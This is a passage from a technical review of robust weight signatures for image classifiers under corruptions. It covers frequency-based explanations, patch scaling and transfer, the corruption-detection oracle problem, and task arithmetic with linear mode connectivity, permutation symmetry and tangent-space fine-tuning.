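The greater similarity in deep layers is harder to interpret, because subtracting the same standard model gives all the differences something in common. Suppose two robust models add unrelated changes $b_1$ and $b_2$ of equal length, and the standard run has its own random deviation $a$. The plain differences are $b_1 - a$ and $b_2 - a$, and if everything is at right angles, their cosine similarity is

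$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

When $b_1$ and $b_2$ are as long as $a$, the similarity is 0.5, even though the two corruptions have nothing in common. When $b_1$ and $b_2$ are three times as long as $a$, it falls to 0.1. Projection changes these values little when $k$ is close to 1. So if corruption training made large, specific changes in the early layers and only random changes in the deep layers, the deep layers would still have the higher similarity. That similarity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the deep layers store a general kind of robustness.

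A control could settle this by training another standard model from the same starting weights, with the images in a different order, and computing its "signature" as if it were a robust model. The size of that signature in each layer would show how much of the robust models' signatures is due to chance. Cai and colleagues don't report such a control, but chance alone is unlikely to produce signatures that are large in the early layers and group by type of corruption.

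### Directions that cluster by family

The cosine similarities between signatures largely reproduce the benchmark's families of noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. To compare this pattern with the models' behaviour, Cai and colleagues tested each specialist on the other corruption types and compared its accuracy with the standard model's. Specialists tended to be more accurate than the standard model on corruptions whose signatures resembled their own, but training on one family sometimes reduced accuracy on another.

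Cai and colleagues link the grouping to the frequencies that each corruption affects, following *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). The random deviation of the standard model can't explain the grouping, because it would raise the similarity of all pairs alike.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves describe gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while narrow, high-frequency waves describe edges and fine texture. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, but both ranges help with classification. Yin and colleagues trained networks that correctly classified over 30% of ImageNet images from blobs of colour, and others that reached 50% from fine detail people can barely see.

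To describe a corruption $C$, they look at the change it makes to an image $X$ and compute the share of high-frequency energy,

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2},$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Random noise has equal energy at all frequencies, which makes it a high-frequency corruption by comparison with photographs. Blur mainly removes fine detail. Fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies. For contrast, this follows from the definition: lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the average by the same factor, so the change has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph itself, apart from its average brightness.

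This explains why training on noise can make a network worse at handling fog. Suppose a photograph has an energy of 100 at low frequencies and 1 at high frequencies, and noise adds 4 to each. The low frequencies are still 25 times as strong as the noise, but the high frequencies are only a quarter as strong. A network trained on such images does best by ignoring fine detail and relying on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes distort.

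Yin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise. They also trained networks on images passed through either a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, or a high-pass filter, which removes only a thin strip of the spectrum that includes the lowest frequencies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over severities for the corrupted images.

| Test images | Standard | Trained on noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
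|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |

The low-pass network was trained without noise, yet its accuracy rose and fell on the same corruptions as the noise-trained network's. The high-pass network showed the opposite pattern. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training also lowered accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 71.9% and under contrast changes from 82.3% to 57.0%. High-pass filtering didn't improve accuracy on either corruption there, so its benefit may depend on the dataset or the filter's cutoff frequency.

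In a more direct test, they added noise of a fixed strength at selected frequencies. When the noise covered only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. At high frequencies, the noise-trained network did far better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that frequency matters similarly in classification tasks that depend on texture. In these tasks, mild fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%, and removing low-frequency components from the images improved it by up to 40%.

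If two corruptions make a network favour the same frequencies, training on either should change the early filters in similar ways, and their signatures should point in similar directions. This is an inference, since Cai and colleagues did not measure the frequency response of their signatures, but their pictures of early feature maps are consistent with it. The pictures show roughly opposite changes to the same kind of filter. A network patched for low contrast responded more strongly to edges, while one patched for impulse noise picked up fewer isolated high-frequency spots.

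Yin and colleagues' results also support the idea that the same remedy works for related corruptions. For each of 13 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, they trained on all the others and tested on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2% after training that included other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, although the training set included contrast and brightness changes. Fog had less room to improve, but its error rate also fell by only 6%, compared with 79% for impulse noise.

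### Limits of the frequency account

Whether training helps against a corruption depends on more than frequency. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same average energy as fog at every frequency. Training on it made a network more robust to low-frequency disturbances, but accuracy on foggy images fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in photographs. A weight direction for fog must therefore reflect more than the frequencies that fog affects.

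The families don't correspond neatly to frequencies either. In a spectral analysis of Tiny-ImageNet, *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) found that some digital corruptions resemble noise, others resemble blur, and pixelation resembles neither. Yin and colleagues treat many blurs as high-frequency corruptions, whereas Gao and colleagues call Gaussian blur a low-frequency one. They disagree partly about what to measure, since blur removes high frequencies and leaves low ones.

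Gao and colleagues' results also don't fit the account well. Fine-tuning their transformer on blur did not noticeably change its accuracy on noisy images, or vice versa. If both kinds of fine-tuning had made the network rely less on fine detail, each should have improved accuracy on the other corruption. However, a pre-trained transformer fine-tuned on only 10,000 corrupted images may not need to change which frequencies it relies on. Gao and colleagues also did not test fog or contrast.

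A network can become more robust to noise without losing robustness to fog. Yin and colleagues also tried AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mixture of image operations. They removed the operations that change contrast or brightness. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 78.3% under shot noise, from 90.0% to 94.6% in fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% under contrast changes.

Training on noise can avoid the loss of accuracy in fog if the noise covers only part of each image. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added Gaussian noise to one random square per image while training a small transformer without labels. On corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 40.2% in fog and from 45.8% to 47.8% under contrast changes, but fell from 37.2% to 35.4% under Gaussian blur. The rest of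 each image keeps its fine detail, so training pushes the network less strongly to ignore high frequencies altogether. How training on noise changes the weights, and whether it harms accuracy in fog, thus depends on how the noise is added to the images.

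## Adding robustness to one corruption: strength, cost and transfer

Adding the signature for a corruption to a standard model's weights makes the model much more robust to that corruption. For each of the 19 corruption types, Cai and colleagues added the matching signature to a standard model at full strength ($\alpha = 1$) and measured its accuracy on test images with that corruption at severity 5. They also tried signatures restricted to the first five layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 19 types.

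| Model | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.44 | 36.76 | 23.58 | 29.65 |
| One model trained on all types | 84.34 | 56.95 | 43.64 | 47.96 |
| Separate model for each type | 88.97 | 64.72 | 51.55 | 55.97 |
| Standard + signature, all layers | 75.35 | 52.58 | 43.63 | 53.64 |
| Standard + signature, first five layers | 84.86 | 58.78 | 44.66 | 52.84 |

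The five-layer signature provides 75% to 88% of the improvement from using a separate model for each corruption type. It also does slightly better than a single model trained on all types, but this comparison favors the patched model because it always receives the right patch.

### What the first five layers contribute

This is good evidence for the claim about location, because the first five layers of VGG-16 hold less than 4% of its weights. It is also more direct than the evidence from surgical fine-tuning, where Lee and colleagues chose which layers could change, because the new weights here come from robust models that were free to change in every layer.

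On CIFAR-10, extending the signature from five layers to all of them lowers robust accuracy from 84.86% to 75.35%. Cai and colleagues conclude that high-level features have little to do with robustness, but the projection could also explain the drop. The separate model reaches 88.97%, and the fully patched network differs from it only by a multiple of the standard model's own movement (and perhaps in its normalisation statistics). This difference must therefore account for the 13.6-point gap. The separate models' changes to their deep layers may well be useful.

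On the ResNet-50, the full signature scores only 2.3 points below the separate models and slightly above the five-layer signature. Cai and colleagues trained this network at a tenth of the learning rate they used for VGG-16. If its weights changed less as a result, the projection would have less change to put in the wrong place.

One could test whether the deep layers' changes are needed by copying a separate model's first five layers, unprojected, into the standard model. An accuracy close to 88.97% would mean they aren't. Cai and colleagues don't report this test, but they did vary the number of layers in the signature. VGG-16 got worse as they added later layers, while the ResNet-50 stopped improving on most corruptions after about five. A "layer" in the ResNet-50 is probably a block of several layers, because the storage figures imply about 470,000 weights per signature (about 2% of the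 network), while the first five convolutional layers hold fewer than 100,000.

Accuracy improved on all 19 corruption types in all four columns of the table, but the gains varied widely. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 50.92% to 82.08% under Gaussian noise and from 41.29% to 78.77% under reduced contrast, but only from 80.72% to 84.26% under JPEG compression, which had done little damage before the patch. The gain under noise is again larger than one would expect from the algebra of undoing a fixed corruption. The gain under reduced contrast is harder to attribute to the weights, because new normalisation statistics might provide much of it without any patch.

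### Scaling the patch

The signatures come from networks trained at severity 5, but lowering $\alpha$ weakens them. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, Cai and colleagues found that patched models did best at severity 5 with $\alpha$ at 0.9 or 1, and at severity 3 with $\alpha$ at about 0.6. This is evidence for the arithmetic claim because no network in the experiment had trained at severity 3, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that a network partway between two others will work.

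The two-pixel network from the discussion of surgical fine-tuning shows why a partial patch can suit a milder corruption. Its original weights are $(1, -2)$, and the repaired weights for a blur that mixes 25% of each pixel into the other are $(2.5, -3.5)$. The patch is the difference, $(1.5, -1.5)$. Suppose the blur mixes only 15%. The image $(1.0,\ 0.2)$ becomes $(0.88,\ 0.32)$, and the correct output is 0.6.

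| $\alpha$ | Weights | Output, mild blur | Output, clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, −2.00) | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.43 | (1.64, −2.64) | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| 1 | (2.50, −3.50) | 1.08 | 1.80 |

The full patch overcorrects the mild blur, while 43% of it gives the right answer.

In a larger image, no single $\alpha$ is exactly right. Suppose a strong blur leaves coarse patterns at 80% of their strength and fine ones at 25%, and a mild blur leaves them at 90% and 50%. The full repair multiplies coarse patterns by 1.25 and fine ones by 4, but the mild blur requires factors of only 1.11 and 2. The coarse patterns therefore need an $\alpha$ of 0.44 and the fine ones 0.33. A value in between is roughly right for both, which may be enough for a classifier.

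The last column of the two-pixel table shows that a patch correcting blurred images distorts the output for sharp ones, and that the distortion grows with $\alpha$. Cai and colleagues likewise found that clean accuracy falls gradually as $\alpha$ rises. Their main comparison lists the patched CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy as 92.59%, the same as the standard model's, because they removed the patch before testing on clean images. The model trained on all corruption types scored 89.58% with its robustness in place. The two figures therefore show that removing the patch restores clean accuracy, but not that the model keeps that accuracy while the patch is applied.

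### Storage

Storing a standard VGG-16 with 19 separate robust models takes 1,177.6 megabytes, while storing it with 19 five-layer signatures takes 101.0. Rounding the signatures from 32 to 16 bits per weight reduces the total to 79.9 megabytes and lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 0.1 points. At 8 bits the total is 69.4 megabytes, but robust accuracy falls to 82.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.66% to 39.40% on Tiny-ImageNet. The ResNet-50 loses almost no robust accuracy at 8 bits. Most of the saving comes from leaving out the later layers, since a signature for all layers is as large as a whole model.

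Cai and colleagues also argue that signatures tolerate rounding better than whole networks do. When they rounded all the weights of a standard ResNet-50 to 16 bits, its clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet dropped from 65.72% to 40.27%. This loss is surprisingly large, because 16 bits allow 65,536 values. In *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic*, networks stayed close to full accuracy even at 4 bits. The loss may therefore come from the rounding method, and Cai and colleagues accept that a better one might preserve the whole network's robustness.

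### Signatures from other datasets

A signature that contained only robustness to fog should be similar whichever dataset the network was trained on. Cai and colleagues compared the signatures of VGG-16 networks trained on different datasets. For the same corruption, the cosine similarity between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 signatures was always above 0.5 and sometimes reached 0.8, while between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet it was always above 0.3 and sometimes reached 0.5. Signatures for different corruptions mostly had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

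These values are far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 555,000 weights have a similarity very close to zero. They also can't come from subtracting the same standard model, because each dataset had its own. The similarity between different corruptions suggests that all the signatures share a small component, perhaps a general effect of training on degraded images. The rest of the agreement is specific to the corruption.

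Cai and colleagues then patched networks with signatures from other datasets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with all signatures rounded to 16 bits.

| Source of the signatures | CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-100 model | Tiny-ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 65.44 | 36.76 | 23.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.76 | 55.65 | 32.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.01 | 58.62 | 33.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 71.43 | 44.94 | 44.25 |

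A signature borrowed from one CIFAR dataset gives a network trained on the other about 90% of the gain from that network's own signature. The share is a little under half when the signature goes from either CIFAR dataset to Tiny-ImageNet, and about a third in the other direction. The two CIFAR datasets contain images of the same size and kind, while Tiny-ImageNet's are larger, so a blur of the same nominal severity may affect the first filters differently.

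The quantisation paper contains a formula that relates similarity to transfer. Let $\rho_R$ be the weight change that would be best for the receiving network, and $\rho_D$ the change borrowed from a donor. If the receiver's loss rises quadratically around $\rho_R$, the best multiple of $\rho_D$ achieves a fraction

$$\cos^2(\rho_D, \rho_R)$$

of the possible improvement. For example, let $\rho_R = (1, 0)$ and $\rho_D = (0.8,\ 0.6)$, with the loss equally steep in both directions. The cosine is 0.8. The best multiple is also 0.8, which leads to the point $(0.64,\ 0.48)$. Its squared distance from $\rho_R$ is 0.36, compared with 1 before patching, so the patch achieves 64% of the improvement.

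In general, the cosine in the formula gives more weight to directions in which the loss is steep. With ordinary cosines of 0.3 to 0.5, the formula would predict that CIFAR-10 signatures provide 9 to 25% of the possible gain on Tiny-ImageNet, but they provided 42%. The signatures may align better in the directions that most affect the loss than in weight space as a whole, although the comparison is rough because the formula applies to loss and the experiment measured accuracy.

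The most ambitious transfer was to a VGG-16 for full ImageNet, where training on corrupted images takes a lot of computation. The network's average accuracy under corruption was 11.14%. CIFAR-10 signatures raised this to 13.47%, CIFAR-100 signatures to 14.55% and Tiny-ImageNet signatures to 17.53%. The Tiny-ImageNet signatures helped more than a short period of direct training on corrupted ImageNet images, which reached 14.52% with the same amount of computation. Even with the right patch for each image, the network still misclassified more than four in five corrupted images.

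### How much the shared start explains

Cai and colleagues' experiments show that a signature transfers between datasets, but not that it transfers between networks that started from different weights. They write that a signature keeps working when the standard model is "completely re-trained on a different dataset". In their default set-up, though, every network started from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights, whichever dataset it was trained on afterwards. The ImageNet network they patched may even have been that pretrained model, with no further training, although they don't specify this.

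The starting model seems to matter, since signatures transferred less well when the robust models started from a standard model trained from scratch. A universal direction for fog should depend less on the starting model.

More recent work has tested ordinary task vectors on models that don't share a starting point. In *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025) took two vision transformers with the same design, pre-trained on different image collections. They fine-tuned one on eight classification tasks and added the resulting task vectors to the other. The second model's average accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.81% to 51.48%. In a similar experiment in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) added task vectors one at a time, and average accuracy fell from 62.19%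 to 54.24%.

Son and colleagues also looked at why this fails. The two transformers arranged images in much the same way relative to one another, but the individual coordinates of their activations hardly matched. A task vector is a sum of products, each combining an activation entering a layer with a gradient at its output. To move the vector from model A to model B, one therefore has to translate both sides:

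$$\hat\tau_B = R_{\text{out}}^\top\, \tau_A\, R_{\text{in}}.$$

Son and colleagues estimated the rotation matrices $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ from a few labelled images without training either network. With 100 images, applying only $R_{\text{in}}$ gave 61.18%, applying only $R_{\text{out}}$ gave 70.45%, and applying both gave 79.66%. Fine-tuning the receiving model gave 92.88%. An earlier method that only reorders the hidden units reached 63.74%, so differences in the order of the units were not the main obstacle to transfer.

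Kawamoto and colleagues reached 71.90% by training their rotations on 100 labelled images per task. But fine-tuning the model on the same images gave 72.88%, so much of what the rotations added may have come from those images rather than from the task vectors.

Both experiments concern new tasks and transformers, and robustness in the first layers of a convolutional network could be easier to move. The first layer's input is pixels, which mean the same thing in every network, so only its outputs would need translating. But a signature added directly to a separately pre-trained VGG-16 would probably do little good, though Cai and colleagues don't report that test.

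The shared start can't be the whole explanation either. All the networks in the transfer table appear to have had it, yet borrowed signatures provided from 31% to 91% of the gain that a network's own signature gave. A shared start probably makes transfer possible, and the similarity of the images then determines how much robustness transfers.

### The oracle problem

Patched models need an oracle to choose the right signature for each test image, whereas the model trained on all corruption types does not. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their comparison with separate models is fair because those have the same oracle. In practice, a system would have to decide whether an image is corrupted, identify the type of corruption, and judge its severity, since the best $\alpha$ depends on severity.

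One can estimate how accurate such a system would have to be. Suppose it picks the right patch for a share $q$ of corrupted images, and a wrong patch neither helps nor harms. On CIFAR-10, the five-layer signatures then match the model trained on all types when

$$84.86\,q + 65.44\,(1-q) = 84.34,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.97$. With the ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the signatures have a larger lead, 79% would be enough. Mistaking clean images for corrupted ones would have a further cost, because it would lower clean accuracy.

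Cai and colleagues expect mistakes to do little damage, since a signature for one corruption can also protect against similar ones, but they did not test patching with an imperfect oracle. If a wrong patch provides half of the right patch's gain, the required share falls to 95% on CIFAR-10 and to 58% for the ResNet-50. Their specialists sometimes lost accuracy on other families of corruption, so confusing noise with fog may do harm, though confusing two kinds of noise should not.

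Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, repaired networks for one corruption at a time and got a more encouraging result. Their method alternates between training the network to rely on the same regions in a corrupted image as in the clean original, and ordinary fine-tuning on both images. They tested each of 15 repaired networks on the 14 other corruptions, giving 210 combinations. On CIFAR-10-C, performance got worse in only 7 combinations, 6 with the network repaired for contrast and 1 with the network repaired for fog. On ImageNet-C, performance stayed the same or improved in 138 combinations, and in the others the corruption error rose by an average of only 0.84 points.

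A wrong specialist is therefore seldom much worse than the original network. But the 97% requirement on CIFAR-10 already assumes that wrong patches do no harm. To lower it substantially, they would have to provide a good part of the right patch's gain. AR2's networks may also be more forgiving than Cai and colleagues', because they trained on clean images as well and on corruptions at severity 3. (When Zhang and colleagues compare their mCE of 54.0 on ImageNet-C with AugMix's 64.1, they too set a separate network for each corruption against a single network for all of them.)

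Some systems replace the oracle with a trained classifier. *Sit Back and Relax* (2023) describes a driving network that stores separate normalisation scales and shifts for each weather condition. A small classifier predicts the current weather from the network's shallow features. Shallow features are a sensible choice because clean and shifted images were also easiest to tell apart there in the clustering experiment with ZOTTA. In driving, the weather also stays the same over many frames, so a system could pool its predictions across them, whereas the benchmark's images are unrelated.

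Telling 19 corruption types apart may not be necessary. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) combines two specialist models, one for high-frequency and one for low-frequency corruptions. This improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy more than an ordinary ensemble of the same size did. Signatures cluster by corruption family, so one signature per family might work almost as well as 19, but Cai and colleagues didn't try this.

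### Replications and follow-up work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the corruption experiments as of December 2026. The accuracy figures for signatures therefore all come from one group, which tested two architectures before large pre-trained transformers became the usual choice for such experiments.

The closest follow-up is the quantisation paper, which cites Cai and colleagues and tests the same idea on robustness to rounded weights. It covers 14 pre-trained networks, 22 vision tasks and 11 language tasks. The two training runs behind each difference shared their settings and random seed, so less of the difference should be due to chance. At full strength, some differences improved the receiving network and others harmed it. Harm became rare when the researchers chose the strength for each pair of tasks using validation images from the receiving task.

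The best donor in that work was a network trained on ImageNet, whose difference helped almost every other vision network. Tiny-ImageNet signatures, by contrast, gave CIFAR networks only about a third of the possible robustness to corruptions. Robustness to rounding may be easier to transfer because rounding disturbs the weights directly, whatever the images look like, while the effect of a blur depends on the size and content of the image. All the receiving networks again shared their pre-trained weights with the donor.

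## Task arithmetic: when adding weight differences works

Robust weight signatures are a variant of task vectors, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The paper showed that adding task vectors to a network can give it new abilities, and subtracting them can remove old ones. But most of the tasks it tested, such as reading house numbers and recognising satellite images, have little in common. Whether the same arithmetic should work for corruptions depends on why it works for separate tasks.

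### Adding and subtracting tasks

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on eight classification tasks: cars, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and two sets of satellite images. CLIP matches images to written class names, so a new task doesn't require new layers, and all the models have the same set of weights. If $\theta_0$ is the shared starting point and $\tau_t$ is the vector for task $t$, the combined model is

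$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t.$$

They chose the strength $\lambda$ using validation images. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they divided the combined model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. This *normalised accuracy* averaged 98.9% for pairs of tasks and 91.2% for the best sum of all eight. However, the largest CLIP model would score roughly 69% without any fine-tuning, since its average accuracy on the eight tasks was 64.8% before fine-tuning and 94.0% after.

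Subtracting a task's vector from the largest model also worked, lowering accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same length in every layer lowered ImageNet accuracy as much but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its size. In GPT-2, a language model, subtracting a vector for toxic comments cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

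The experiment closest to image corruptions used photographs and sketches. To improve a model on sketches of lions without having any, one can combine three other vectors:

$$\tau_{\text{sketched lion}} \approx \tau_{\text{sketched dog}} + (\tau_{\text{photographed lion}} - \tau_{\text{photographed dog}}).$$

Applied to groups of classes instead of lions and dogs, this raised accuracy on the missing group by 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting and labelling a hundred training images. The same formula describes moving robustness from one dataset to another if foggy images replace the sketches, as Cai and colleagues did with their projected differences.

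How well task vectors add also depends on how the models were fine-tuned. High learning rates reduced the accuracy of the summed models more than that of the individual models. Vectors from the first few hundred steps gave nearly the same accuracy when added as vectors from full fine-tuning.

Vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and Ilharco and colleagues speculate that this keeps them from interfering. But vectors at right angles can still interfere. For example, the network from the introduction multiplies its input by two weights, which start at $(1, 2)$. The vectors $(0.4, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6)$ are at right angles. For an input of 1, adding them separately raises the output by 0.8 and 0.6, but adding both raises it by 1.64 instead of 1.4.

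### When two networks can be averaged

All of these models came from the same pre-trained weights. To see why that matters, one can measure what happens on the straight line between two trained networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the *barrier* between networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ as

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(E(\theta_A)+E(\theta_B)\big),$$

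where $E$ is the error rate. If two networks each get 8% of images wrong and the worst network between them gets 90% wrong, the barrier is 82 points. Two networks are *linearly mode connected* if the barrier is about zero (below 2 points in their experiments). As *Model Merging* (2026) puts the practical consequence, one can then merge the networks by interpolation without losing performance.

Frankle and colleagues copied a network, trained both copies on the same data with different random orders and image alterations, and measured the barrier between them. When they copied the network before any training, the barrier was so high that networks between the two copies did no better than random guessing. The only exception was a small network for handwritten digits. When they trained the network briefly before copying it, the barrier disappeared. On CIFAR-10, this took 1.5% of the full training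 time for a VGG-16 and 3% for a ResNet-20. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it took 20%.

Pre-training on another dataset has the same effect. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained pairs of networks on new images, starting both networks in a pair from either the same ImageNet pre-trained weights or the same random weights. They found no barrier between the pre-trained networks but clear barriers between the randomly initialised ones. On one collection of photographs, the pre-trained pair ended up 193 units apart in weight space and the randomly initialised pair 815.

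Their distances also allow a rough estimate of how much of a task vector is due to chance. Each fine-tuned network was about 165 units from the pre-trained weights. If two networks move 165 units from the same point and finish 193 apart, the cosine similarity of their movements is

$$1 - \frac{193^2}{2\times165^2} \approx 0.32.$$

So two task vectors for the same task, trained from the same starting weights, shared only about a third of their squared length. The same calculation gives 0.36 for clip art and 0.37 for quick drawings. By comparison, Cai and colleagues' signatures for the same corruption had similarities above 0.5 even between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This may be partly because those signatures cover only the first five layers, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that repeated runs differ less in early layers than in later ones.

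### Hidden units in a different order

Networks that start from different random weights have a further problem, which is that their hidden units may be in a different order. Suppose a layer has weights $W_\ell$ and constant terms $b_\ell$, and the next layer has weights $W_{\ell+1}$. For any permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the units, the weights

$$W_\ell' = P\,W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell' = P\,b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

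give a network that computes exactly the same function. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{35160}$ such reorderings for VGG-16.

Averaging the weights of two networks can destroy the function they compute if their hidden units are in different orders. For example, a network with two inputs and two hidden units computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ if its hidden units have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and its last layer has weights $(1, -1)$. Swapping the units changes the hidden weights to $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ and the last-layer weights to $(-1, 1)$, but doesn't change the output for any input. Averaging the two networks' weights gives both hidden units weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and makes both last-layer weights zero, so the output is always zero.

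Ainsworth and colleagues try to undo the reordering before averaging. Their fastest method reorders each layer of network B in turn to match network A's weights as closely as possible, and repeats until nothing changes. It usually takes seconds to minutes and needs no images. On handwritten digits, the barrier vanished. On CIFAR-10, it vanished for ResNets that were much wider than usual, but not for those of normal width. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%.

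Later results are mixed. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much bigger loss of performance from this kind of merging than Ainsworth and colleagues did, although the merged networks were more robust to perturbations. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) transfers the changes made by fine-tuning, after reordering, from a network pre-trained on a tenth of ImageNet to one pre-trained on all of it. With some further fine-tuning, the second network reached nearly the same low-loss region as it would have with ordinary fine-tuning.

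### Why robustness differences need a common trained start

These experiments may explain why Cai and colleagues could not get useful signatures from a shared random start. Their standard and robust models would have lost their linear connection, as Frankle and colleagues' copies did just from seeing the images in different random orders and with different random alterations. The difference between two such models includes the changes that produce robustness, but also many that work only with the rest of the robust model's weights. Adding part of the difference to the standard model therefore mixes two incompatible networks.

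The cause is probably that a hidden unit in a given position learns different features in the two runs, not that the units are exactly swapped. Both starting points that worked for Cai and colleagues were fully trained networks, whose units had already learned particular features.

One could test this explanation by measuring the barrier between a standard and a robust model. Cai and colleagues leave how well such models are connected to future work. The explanation also predicts that the two runs don't need to start from a fully trained model. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, about 1,000 steps of clean training before the runs separate might be enough. But Frankle and colleagues trained both copies on the same kind of images, and training one copy on fog could create a barrier even if the runs separate after that point.

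### What the linear approximation predicts

A shared start keeps fine-tuned networks close together, which suggests a simple explanation of task arithmetic. If the weights move only slightly, one can approximate the output by a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_t \alpha_t\,\tau_t^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how strongly the output responds to each weight, and $\alpha_t$ is the strength of each vector. Each vector contributes its own term, regardless of which other vectors are added.

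In the two-weight network, the gradient at $(1, 2)$ is $(2, 1)$. By the linear approximation, the noise vector $(0.4, -0.1)$ from the introduction should raise the output by 0.7, and the fog vector $(-0.1, 0.6)$ should raise it by 0.4. The true increases are 0.66 and 0.34. With both vectors added, the approximation gives an output of 3.10 and the network returns 3.25, a larger error than for either vector alone.

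Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether this approximation explains the results with CLIP. They fine-tuned the models as usual, then inserted the task vectors into the linear formula instead of the real network. If only the linear part mattered, accuracy should have stayed about the same. They also fine-tuned in the *tangent space*, using the linear formula during training too, so that the vectors would suit it. The table gives accuracy after adding all eight vectors, with normalised accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. The models run from the smallest (ViT-B/32) to the largest (ViT-L/14).

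| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task vectors | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 (76.5) | 75.5 (80.0) | 85.1 (88.8) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearised afterwards | 57.1 (81.9) | 65.0 (85.2) | 75.2 (90.0) |
| Fine-tuning in the tangent space | 76.5 (85.4) | 81.3 (86.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |

Linearising the models after fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points, so ordinary task arithmetic must also depend on nonlinear effects. Normalised accuracy still rose, because each linearised model was much worse at its own task but lost a smaller share of its accuracy when combined with the others. Fine-tuning in the tangent space avoided most of the initial loss and produced the best combined models.

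It also made subtraction more precise. On the smallest model, subtracting a task's vector reduced accuracy on that task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% when the vector came from ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy was almost the same with both methods.

### Weight disentanglement

Since linearity isn't necessary, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for a condition that is. Let $D_t$ be the set of images that belong to task $t$, and suppose that these sets don't overlap. A network is *weight disentangled* for these tasks if

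$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = g_0(x) + \sum_t g_t(x;\,\alpha_t\tau_t),$$

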